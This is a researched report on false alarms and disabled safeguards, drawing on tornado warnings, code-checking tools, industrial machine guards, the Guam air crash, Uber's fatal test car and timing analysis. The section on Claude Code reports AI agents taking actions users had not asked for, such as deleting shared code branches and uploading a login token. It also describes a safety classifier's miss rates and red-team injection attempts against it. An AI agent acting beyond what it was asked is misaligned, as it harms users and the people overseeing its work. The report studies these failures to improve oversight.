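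A simpler possibility is that the ratio may reflect the effect of another factor, such as storm strength. Everyone in a county has the same ratio, so the 804 households provide only 17 values, each tied to a different storm. Those storms ranged from false alarms to tornadoes strong enough to destroy well-built houses, and the model did not include their strength. The survey's response rate was 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

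A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, analysed four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, 87% to 88% of the tornado warnings in participants' counties had been false, but participants put the figure at about 39%. The actual and perceived rates were almost uncorrelated. A county's actual rate did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken it.

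Participants had mixed feelings about false alarms. After a false alarm, 44% expected to be a little more critical of future warnings, but 58% expected to be more likely to listen and follow directions. They reported more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. People who had not acted in a past tornado more often said they had thought the storm was no threat (33%) than that they had not believed the warning was accurate (11%).

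The survey also has weaknesses. Respondents may have misremembered what they did or exaggerated how sensibly they would behave, and false alarms were so common in most of these counties that there was little variation to study. In another regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service, and that this loss of trust reduced their intention to respond. A cry-wolf effect therefore remains plausible for tornado warnings, but its size is unknown and it may differ between regions.

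Forecasters have acted on the theory anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes an expert who said that forecasters' skill had not changed but they were using "a higher threshold for warning". With a higher threshold, forecasters issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that in 9 of 12 years the agency met its goal of keeping false alarms to at most 71% of warnings. It consistently missed its goals of detecting 72% of tornadoes and giving 13 minutes' notice.

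It is doubtful whether this exchange saves lives. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the length of notice had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the agency could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to improve detection, or by accepting worse detection to reduce false alarms. Bewley and colleagues found that the agency's parent body did not assess how well its warnings were communicated to the public, and had no official measure of progress in reducing deaths. The agency can therefore tell whether it is giving fewer false alarms, but not whether more people take shelter as a result.

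### Program-checking tools

Software companies can sometimes see the effect of false alarms more directly, because programmers who distrust a checking tool may stop using it. These tools search a program for mistakes without running it. A sound tool would report every possible mistake of a certain kind, but also many that could never occur, because it allows for the impossible combinations of events described earlier.

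Coverity, a company that sold a tool for finding mistakes in code, gave up soundness to make the tool's reports more believable. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) write in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that programmers began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. Programmers also dismissed true reports as false when they didn't understand them, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false reports below 20% for its established checks, and it usually chose fewer false reports over finding more mistakes.

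Google set a stricter limit, described in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). New checks shown to programmers during code review had to produce less than 10% "effective false positives", meaning reports that the programmer took no action on, even if they were correct. This in effect capped the override rate. The cap makes sense for a tool meant to get mistakes fixed, since an ignored report fixes nothing, but it could also remove a check for a serious mistake that programmers find hard to recognise.

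Both accounts are companies' descriptions of their own experience, not controlled experiments. Coverity also had to keep its customers, who notice false reports more readily than missed mistakes. Still, the described sequence, in which programmers lose trust and then misjudge true reports, links disbelief to harm more closely than an override rate can.

### Permission prompts in AI coding agents

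An AI coding agent is a language model that can write files and run commands on a computer. A mistaken command can delete work or publish confidential data. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve every command and every change to a file, though most were routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls these default settings "purposefully conservative".

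In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, but this took effort to set up and interfered with tasks that needed the network. They could also turn the prompts off with a setting whose name includes "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic's own incident log contained examples of the danger, including an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

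By August the approval rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active command-line users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw by writing rules that approved certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

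The approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. If 2 of every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so they did read some of what it asked them. (A user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another way of doing the job, however safe it is.)

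Anthropic therefore ran a test with commands known to be dangerous. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command, which would not run, replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, an AI system that decides whether to allow an action.

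| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Combining their decisions would have stopped only six more dangerous commands than the classifier alone. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with a run of harmless prompts teaching people to click through, although tiredness could also cause it.

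This is much better evidence of harm than the approval rate, because it counts the dangerous commands that people let through. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not have destroyed anything of theirs, and programmers protecting their own work might read more carefully. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

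### How the classifier replaced the prompts

The classifier lets obviously harmless actions through and checks the rest in two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer way without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

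In March, Anthropic published the error rates for both stages, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage misses more dangerous actions but raises far fewer false alarms. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is worth having if that action does less harm than the needless blocks would have done. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger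 but had wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Anthropic acknowledged in March that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The classifier nevertheless became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

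Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that teams using the classifier complete about 25% more code changes, and it wants customers to leave its agents running for hours. Outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented dangerous actions, and the share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it was reading, and failed in all 720 attempts. That is little evidence of the classifier's effect, since such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the same models without it.

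These studies also don't show whether people approved dangerous commands because they no longer believed the prompts or because they were tired of interruptions, like the operators who disconnect an alarm. Anthropic removed the interruptions and most of the human decisions together, so its results can't separate these explanations. It could test them by showing people only the actions that the classifier flags. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 17% of those prompts would be for dangerous actions, compared with 0.1% when users have to approve everything. If people still approved nearly every dangerous command, the looseness of the original prompts could not be the main reason.

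## Switching safeguards off

Disconnecting an alarm, unlike ignoring a single warning, removes the chance to respond to later warnings, often for other people too. Users of coding agents do this when they turn off permission prompts, and factory workers have long disabled machine guards. Many guards have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the door. Workers can bypass it with a spare key, a screw or a piece of sheet metal that makes the switch behave as if the door were shut.

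### How often people defeat machine guards

The best-known estimate of how often protective devices on machines are defeated comes from a German study, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). It collected 940 questionnaires in spring and summer 2004, mostly from people attending safety courses run by accident insurers. The respondents worked in metalworking companies or inspected them, and about 65% were inspectors or safety specialists. On average, they estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were defeated permanently or temporarily. The companies' own safety specialists estimated just under a third.

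DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, announced that about 1,000 experts had found "at least 37%" of all stationary industrial machines to be affected. This claim is stronger than the study supports. The respondents estimated the share of devices affected, not machines, and only in metalworking. The 37% was also an average of their estimates, not a minimum.

Inspectors separately examined about 200 machines for the study. They filled in the detailed questionnaire only when they found a defeated safeguard or somebody told them about one, so these cases help explain why people defeat safeguards but don't show how often they do it.

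A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gathered 839 responses between 2020 and 2022 through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The total was 39.6% in wood and metal companies. Comparing the two surveys does not show whether the problem has shrunk, because one covered devices and the other covered machines. Anyone could answer the second survey, and people who had seen a lot of tampering may have been keener to do so.

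Evidence from other countries is similar but less precise. According to ISSA, an international association of social security bodies, German and Swiss accident insurers found that tampering had become very widespread, but ISSA gives a percentage only for Germany. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, commissioned a study of computer-controlled machine tools, which is summarised in *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*. The study found that managers, supervisors and operators considered defeating interlocks normal, and that it was common on partly computerised machines. HSE warns that the sample was small and may not represent British engineering as a whole.

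The number of injuries is also uncertain. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, reports that safety experts attribute about a quarter of accidents on stationary machines to defeated safeguards. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports about 10,000 injuries a year, based on the later German survey. But when Apfeld and colleagues looked for a count in the accident statistics, the records did not identify tampering.

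### Inconvenience and false triggering

Most of the evidence from workshops concerns guards that work correctly but get in the way, rather than guards that stop a machine when nothing is wrong, which resemble the false alarms in the previous section. A technician adjusting a cutting tool may need to watch it closely while it moves. If the machine runs only with its door shut, the technician has a reason to defeat the interlock even if it has never stopped the machine by mistake.

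When Apfeld and colleagues asked respondents why people defeated safeguards, 43% of the answers concerned time. Working faster accounted for 22%, time or performance pressure for 14%, and higher production for 7%. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often defeated safeguards, and about half named setting up and repair. The British study also found that people defeated safeguards when setting machines, testing programs, clearing metal shavings and smoothing rough edges.

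The type of safeguard also matters. DGUV found that 45% of respondents thought people defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, but only 15% thought so of a group that included light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and two-hand controls. DGUV's explanation is that workers find these devices less of a hindrance. The difference may also suggest that false triggering is not the main motive, since a light barrier can stop a machine when a stray object crosses the beam. The comparison is rough because the survey did not measure how often each type triggered falsely.

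In terms of the bypass condition, an awkward guard raises the gain from bypassing it but doesn't necessarily change the worker's estimate of the risk. False triggering can both raise the gain and lower the estimated risk. A more accurate sensor would reduce false triggering, but it wouldn't help a technician who needs to watch a moving tool behind a steel door.

### Scoring the incentive to defeat a guard

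ISO 14119 is an international standard for interlocks on guards. *Protection against manipulation*, a page by the safety equipment company Pilz, explains that designers must prevent tampering in every operating mode, including automatic operation and setting up. The standard suggests using an assessment matrix that DGUV publishes. For each task in each operating mode, assessors consider what a worker would gain by defeating the safeguard. A guard may be no trouble during automatic production but make it almost impossible to clear a jam, so a single score for the whole machine would hide the problem. According to Hofmann, companies should treat a machine with a high incentive for tampering as unsafe and not operate it.

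Haghighi (2020), in *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool*, developed a more detailed version for machines already in use. It has four steps:

1. List the activities that people carry out on the machine and the operating mode for each.
2. Investigate whether bypassing exists for each activity.
3. Go through 72 possible incentives and mark each one present as having a slight or a significant effect.
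4. Rate the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high.

The incentives to bypass safeguards cover ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, workers' behaviour and the company's attitude. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes how Haghighi first tried the tool on five accident reports. She and her colleagues then had five safety practitioners at four manufacturing companies in Quebec apply it to 18 machines and 37 activities.

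One of the machines was a conveyor inside an enclosure with an interlock. The practitioners assessed the same enclosure for three tasks.

| Task | Operating mode | Incentives present | Probability of bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a jam | Automatic or manual | 45 | High |
| Preventive maintenance | Manual | 28 | Moderate |
| Weekly cleaning | Manual | 22 | Moderate |

Workers had incentives to bypass the safeguard when clearing a jam, including easier work, a better view and being able to remove fallen products without stopping production. None of these applied to the weekly cleaning. The company could therefore start with jam clearing, for example by adding a mode in which the conveyor runs slowly and only while the worker holds down a control. A stronger lock would make bypassing harder, but workers would still have to clear jams.

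The ratings depend heavily on the second step, which has three possible answers. Every safeguard that received the middle answer got a moderate rating, whether the practitioners found one incentive or 40. The list of incentives can still suggest what to fix.

The following totals, counted from the detailed results, compare five incentives across the 46 combinations of task and safeguard that the practitioners assessed.

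| Incentive | Combinations where it was present, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Bypassing makes the work easier | 25 |
| The task requires removing the safeguard | 24 |
| The safeguard slows work down | 15 |
| Operators feel the machine is safe without it | 14 |
| False alarms or other failures of the safeguard | 0 |

Some of these safeguards were fences or fixed covers, which cannot give false alarms, but many were interlocks or light curtains, which can. The absence of false alarms therefore supports the view that workers mostly defeat guards for access and speed. Disbelief still plays a part, because in 14 combinations operators thought they would be safe without the guard. They may have thought so because they had worked without it and not been hurt, which is weak evidence of a low risk, as with the foreman's 200 skipped inspections.

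The practitioners were 82% satisfied with the tool, but satisfaction does not show that its ratings are accurate. Researchers would have to test accuracy by comparing the ratings with how often workers later bypassed each guard. The four companies had also volunteered, and companies with more to hide may be less willing to take part.

Defeating a guard often involves more people than the worker at the machine. In the DGUV survey, 51% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the tampering, and 21% had seen a manufacturer's own staff do it. Where managers tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. In those workplaces, 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by tampering, compared with 18% elsewhere. Tolerant managers may encourage tampering, but awkward machines may also lead more workers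 to tamper and more managers to tolerate it.

### The low-altitude warning at Guam

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) switched off most of a safeguard it ran at Guam International Airport. The system warned air traffic controllers when an aircraft was too low or soon would be, but it produced many nuisance alerts. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared new settings in March 1993 that limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covered less than 4% of the area inside its outer edge, and none of the airspace near the airport.

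Staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed to this until they found a better solution, but investigators found no record of the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995. In July evaluators of the facility noted that the warning was inhibited, yet the next version of the software, introduced in April 1996, had the same ring.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul with 254 people on board, approached Guam at night in rain. The radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps and stay above a minimum altitude at each one. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) describes how the captain expected to see the runway and did not fully brief the crew on the instrument approach. He became preoccupied with whether the signal was working and descended below the minimum altitudes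 of 2,000 and then 1,440 feet.

A separate warning device in the cockpit was calling out the aircraft's height. Twelve seconds before impact it announced "minimums", and three seconds later the first officer dismissed its warning about the rate of descent. Six seconds before impact he called for the crew to abandon the landing, and the captain began to do so two seconds later. The aircraft hit a hill about three miles from the airport, and 228 people died. If the captain had begun to climb at the "minimums" call, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.

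According to the findings published by the FAA, the disabled system would have warned the controller about 64 seconds before impact, enough time to alert the crew. The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, together with the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The FAA's deliberate inhibition of the warning and its poor management of the system contributed to the accident.

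A working system might not have saved the flight. The controller was not monitoring the aircraft after passing it to the airport tower, although the rules required it. A different warning system showed a low-altitude alert on another of his displays, from six seconds before impact until at least 23 seconds afterwards, and he missed it. But the disabled system would have given a much earlier warning, with sound as well as a visual signal, so the NTSB had reason to think he would have noticed it.

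The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with changes to reduce nuisance alerts, but it still produced about 18 a day. At that rate, controllers would have received about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash. The earlier evidence on false alarms gives some reason to doubt that they would have treated each one as urgent.

The FAA also checked the system at all 193 sites that had it. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, the settings did not match a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites revealed a previously unknown area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was inhibited. The agency began requiring flight tests of the warning whenever it commissioned a new radar, and periodically afterwards. It planned central oversight of changes to such software.

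Guam is a clear case of an organisation disabling a safeguard because of false alarms, since that is the recorded reason and there is no record of commercial pressure. But the alarms explain only why staff wanted a temporary change. The change lasted two and a half years because nobody had set an end date or made anyone responsible for restoring the warning. The quick adjustment after the crash suggests that the FAA could have reduced the nuisance alerts much earlier without blocking nearly all the warnings, just as engineers can design collision-avoidance systems that rarely interfere with pilots.

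### Uber's one-second pause

On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber added this pause because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

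If there was still a risk of collision after the pause, the software braked up to its limit only when that would avoid the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes this sequence.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards a mobile phone |
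| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision |
| 1.5 | It placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began the pause |
| 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
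| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit her at about 63 km/h |

The software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

The pause probably mattered less than it first appears. When it began, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h, roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. Even if the brakes had reached the software's limit instantly, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop. The software was designed to brake hard only when it could avoid a crash, so it would not have braked hard even without the pause. Removing the pause would have alerted the operator one second earlier, at about the moment they looked up.

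If Uber had removed both the pause and the rule against braking only to reduce damage, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 56 km/h, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase. The lower speed might have made her injuries less severe, but the larger failure was that the software took more than four seconds to recognise the danger.

Uber had also set the car's built-in Volvo collision warning and automatic braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car had no way to prioritise between the systems if both sent a braking command, not because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.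 The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the Volvo system either avoided a dummy or slowed the car significantly.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the operator failed to watch the road, distracted by a television show streaming on the phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing inattention contributed to the crash, and the NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

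The NTSB did not mention the pause in its statement of probable cause. Elsewhere in its report, it accepted that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system. It objected that Uber had combined the pause with a policy of not braking when braking would only make a crash less severe, and had also removed other protection. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Concern about false alarms explains the pause, but not why Uber had so little else in place to protect the woman.

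Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. By then it had changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on, and the two companies had agreed which system had priority in braking. The new software allowed for people crossing the road anywhere and kept an object's movement history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the woman.

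Uber also removed the pause in stages, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase. It reported no increase in false alarms. But its cars now travelled at no more than 40 km/h, down from 72 km/h before the crash, so the result does not show how often they would have braked needlessly at the old speed.

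## Using weaker evidence when the bound cannot be met

An organisation that cannot meet a safety bound may keep all its safeguards on but accept weaker evidence that the system is safe. It may rely on tests where a proof was possible, or on a few million miles of driving where a statistical limit would need a few hundred million. This can be sensible if the organisation can estimate how wrong the weaker evidence might be. Its reason for accepting that evidence also matters, because a tighter analysis can help if the bound was too loose, but not if the method was too expensive or did not fit the system.

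### Measured times plus a margin

The proved time limits in earlier sections come from static analysis, which does not run the program. Measurement is simpler. Engineers run the program many times, note the longest time and often add a margin. If the longest of 3,000 runs took 5 milliseconds, they might add 20% and plan for 6 milliseconds.

Akesson, Nasri and colleagues surveyed 120 practitioners between December 2019 and April 2020 for *A Comprehensive Survey of Industry Practice in Real-time Systems*. Of the 87 who knew how their team estimated worst-case times, 66 used measurement and 33 used static analysis, including 23 who used both. Of the 84 who knew how their team checked that programs met their deadlines, 59 tested for overruns. About three-quarters of the systems had safety-critical parts. The researchers recruited respondents through their own and other academics' contacts, and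 only 16% had no dealings with researchers in the field, so static analysis may be rarer in the rest of the industry.

The survey did not ask why people preferred measurement, but some may not need a strict limit. Sixty-six respondents could say how often their most time-critical function could miss its deadline without causing a failure. Of these, 44 said that it could sometimes miss it, and 20 put the tolerable rate above 1 in 100. For such systems, a proof that the program never misses a deadline is stronger evidence than the decision requires.

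In one well-documented case, the sound method gave tighter limits than measurement did, so looseness does not explain the preference for measurement. Reinhard Wilhelm's *Real Time Spent on Real Time* describes how his research group analysed 12 programs that Airbus had supplied from its flight software. The calculated limits were about 15% above the longest observed times. Airbus's own limits, which it got by measuring and adding a margin, were about twice as far above those times. Airbus went on to use the sound method for several generations of aircraft, starting with the A380, and the European regulator accepted the analysis tool for several time-critical subsystems.

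The cost put off many other companies. The first usable tool took about 14 person-years to develop, and hardly any two potential customers used the same processor configuration, so each needed an expensive new model. According to Wilhelm, companies that had to show they were doing something about timing sometimes preferred a cheaper measurement tool. He co-founded a company that competes with the makers of those tools, so he is not neutral, but his account of the costs also counts against his own product.

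The error in a measured time with a margin added is hard to estimate. A 20% margin might be too small if the tests missed the slowest run, and is unnecessary if they caught it. Statistics help only when the test runs are a fair sample of the runs in service. If 3,000 such runs all finished within 6 milliseconds, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the chance that any one run takes longer. A program that runs 100 times a second could still overrun once every ten seconds on average and be consistent with the test results.

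### Why multicore processors encourage measurement

A multicore processor runs programs at the same time on several processing units, or cores, which usually share memory, so a program on one core may slow down because of what the others are doing. VanderLeest and Thompson (2020), in *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics*, cite an experiment in which a deliberate attack on a shared part of the cache slowed a program 300-fold. If analysts had to allow for that slowdown, they would set a limit of 1.5 seconds for a program that takes 5 milliseconds on its own. That is too long for any flight-control computer, yet ordinary programs on the other cores might add only a millisecond.

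In principle, a more detailed model could rule out most of that slowdown. VanderLeest and Thompson, who work for a company that sells timing measurement tools, consider such a model almost impossible to build, partly because manufacturers do not disclose every detail of their processors. They recommend that engineers first run programs that flood one shared resource at a time, to learn how sensitive the hardware and operating system are, and then time the real application while these programs compete with it. On one customer's eight-core computer, a single flooding program stalled the entire operating system until somebody stopped the program.

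These stress tests are much more informative than timing a program on an idle machine, but they can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst result measured. VanderLeest and Thompson advise engineers not to promise that all interference is bounded, because nobody can test every pattern of access to every shared resource. They suggest limiting the promise to the interference channels that analysts have judged significant. Engineers can test that narrower promise, but it doesn't cover any channel the analysts have missed.

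*Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a neural network to predict how much programs slow down on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer. The researchers penalised the network more for guessing too low than too high. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 72% when they also trained it to attend to the parts of a program that use the shared cache most. In tests on one type of calculation, multiplying tables of numbers, its predictions were never below the measured slowdown. That is encouraging for designers who want to find the vulnerable parts of a program, but the measured slowdown was only the worst that the researchers' own flooding programs could produce.

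Engineers can avoid most of the problem by switching off all cores but one, as 20% of respondents to a survey by Akesson and colleagues did, but this leaves most of the computing power they paid for unused. They could buy a single-core processor instead, but Ruiz reports in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* that these are increasingly scarce. He proposes fixing each task permanently to one core to limit how programs can interfere with each other.

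### What aviation authorities still ask for

Aircraft began using multicore processors about 20 years after the first one appeared in 2001, according to Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*. They name unpredictable timing as a key reason for the delay. For most of that time, aircraft makers did without multicore processors because they lacked a timing bound.

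The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), the US guidance, describes one acceptable way to meet the rules but is not legally binding. It covers the three most critical of five classes of software. A manufacturer that has shown it can control the interference affecting a program may work out that program's worst-case running time separately. Otherwise, it should determine the time by analysis and confirm it by testing on the real processor, with all the software running as it will in service. The FAA warns that simulations are less likely to reveal errors because the mechanisms behind the interference are proprietary.

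This requires more than measuring a program and adding a margin, but not a proof. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022), sets similar objectives. Sharp and colleagues note that it explains what manufacturers must show but deliberately leaves open how. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the guidance with evidence of different strength, and much depends on the assessor's expertise.

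### What happens when an estimate is exceeded

If engineers must work with times that a program may exceed, they can at least find out what a small overrun would do. Zini, Marković and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Butterflies*, show that the effect can be far out of proportion to the overrun. Their example has three tasks that share one core:

| Task | Priority | Due every | Estimated time |
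|---|---|---|---|
| A | Highest | 50 ms | 12 ms |
| B | Middle | 80 ms | 30 ms |
| C | Lowest | 200 ms | 26 ms, 25 ms and 10 ms, in three parts |

Nothing can interrupt a task, or a part of task C, once it has started. If all three tasks fall due together and take exactly their estimated times, the last part of C starts at 147 milliseconds and finishes at 157. Overruns totalling 2 milliseconds delay the finish to 159 milliseconds, which leaves 41 milliseconds before C's deadline at 200.

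With one more millisecond of overrun, C misses its deadline. The last part of C would now start at 150 milliseconds, just when A falls due again. A goes first, B falls due while A is running, and C waits 42 milliseconds for both of them, finishing at 202 milliseconds. An engineer who had seen only the smaller overruns would have thought that C had plenty of time to spare.

Zini and colleagues wrote a program that finds these jumps and produces an example schedule for each. In sets of 25 tasks, it found more than 700 jumps on average in five minutes, while a search that tried every possible overrun in turn found at most one per task. They also examined seven tasks from an industrial challenge that models an automotive workload. At their longest reported running times, these tasks would have needed more processor time than was available, so Zini and colleagues used 90% of those times. The highest-priority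 task could miss its deadline only after a slowdown of about 450%, but a slowdown of about 4% could be enough for the three lowest-priority tasks to miss theirs.

Engineers can use that figure to see where they need more room, but not to predict whether a 4% slowdown will happen. The method gives no upper bound on an overrun, so it would be most useful alongside stress tests. If competing programs slow a task by 20% in the laboratory and the task can tolerate only 4%, the design is inadequate whatever the true worst case is.

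### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network that classifies images can give a wrong answer after somebody makes a change too small for a person to notice. A robustness certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer for a particular image. Analysts can obtain one by interval propagation, or by randomised smoothing, in which they add random noise to many copies of the image and use the network's most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the distance within which the smoothed answer cannot change as

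r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, a is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and b is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Because a and b come from samples, this guarantee holds with a stated confidence, whereas interval propagation gives a proof.

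Suppose each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, a is 90% and b is 10%. The certified distance r is then 0.64, so an attacker could change a single colour value by 0.64 without affecting the answer. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if the attacker changes all of them equally, the certificate covers a change of only 0.0017 in each. That is less than half the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record.

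Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly, with a proof that no change of a given size would alter the result. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after testers have tried to fool it with changes of that size. The share that it would classify correctly under every such change lies between the two, because testers can miss a change that would fool the network and a proof can be too loose to certify a safe image.

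Two studies show the choice developers face. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network specifically so that interval methods could certify it (*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*). Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger network to resist attacks (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). Both used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and allowed the attacker to change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

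| Study | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 46% | 35% | 33% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 94% | 74% | No certificate |

The first network's certificate is tight, with at most about 2 percentage points of slack, but the network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered photographs. Interval bounds on a network trained only for accuracy are usually too wide to certify anything useful, and training that narrows them also makes the network less accurate. A developer who wants a useful product will therefore tend to choose the second network, which also withstood known attacks on more than twice as many images.

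The 74% is an upper limit on the second network's true robustness, and nobody can calculate how far below it the true figure lies. Cullen and colleagues describe a long cycle in which researchers published defences, others defeated them with new attacks, and new defences followed. Accuracy under attack depends on which attacks people have thought of, so even testing on a very large number of images would not remove the uncertainty.

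### Why a certificate may not provide security

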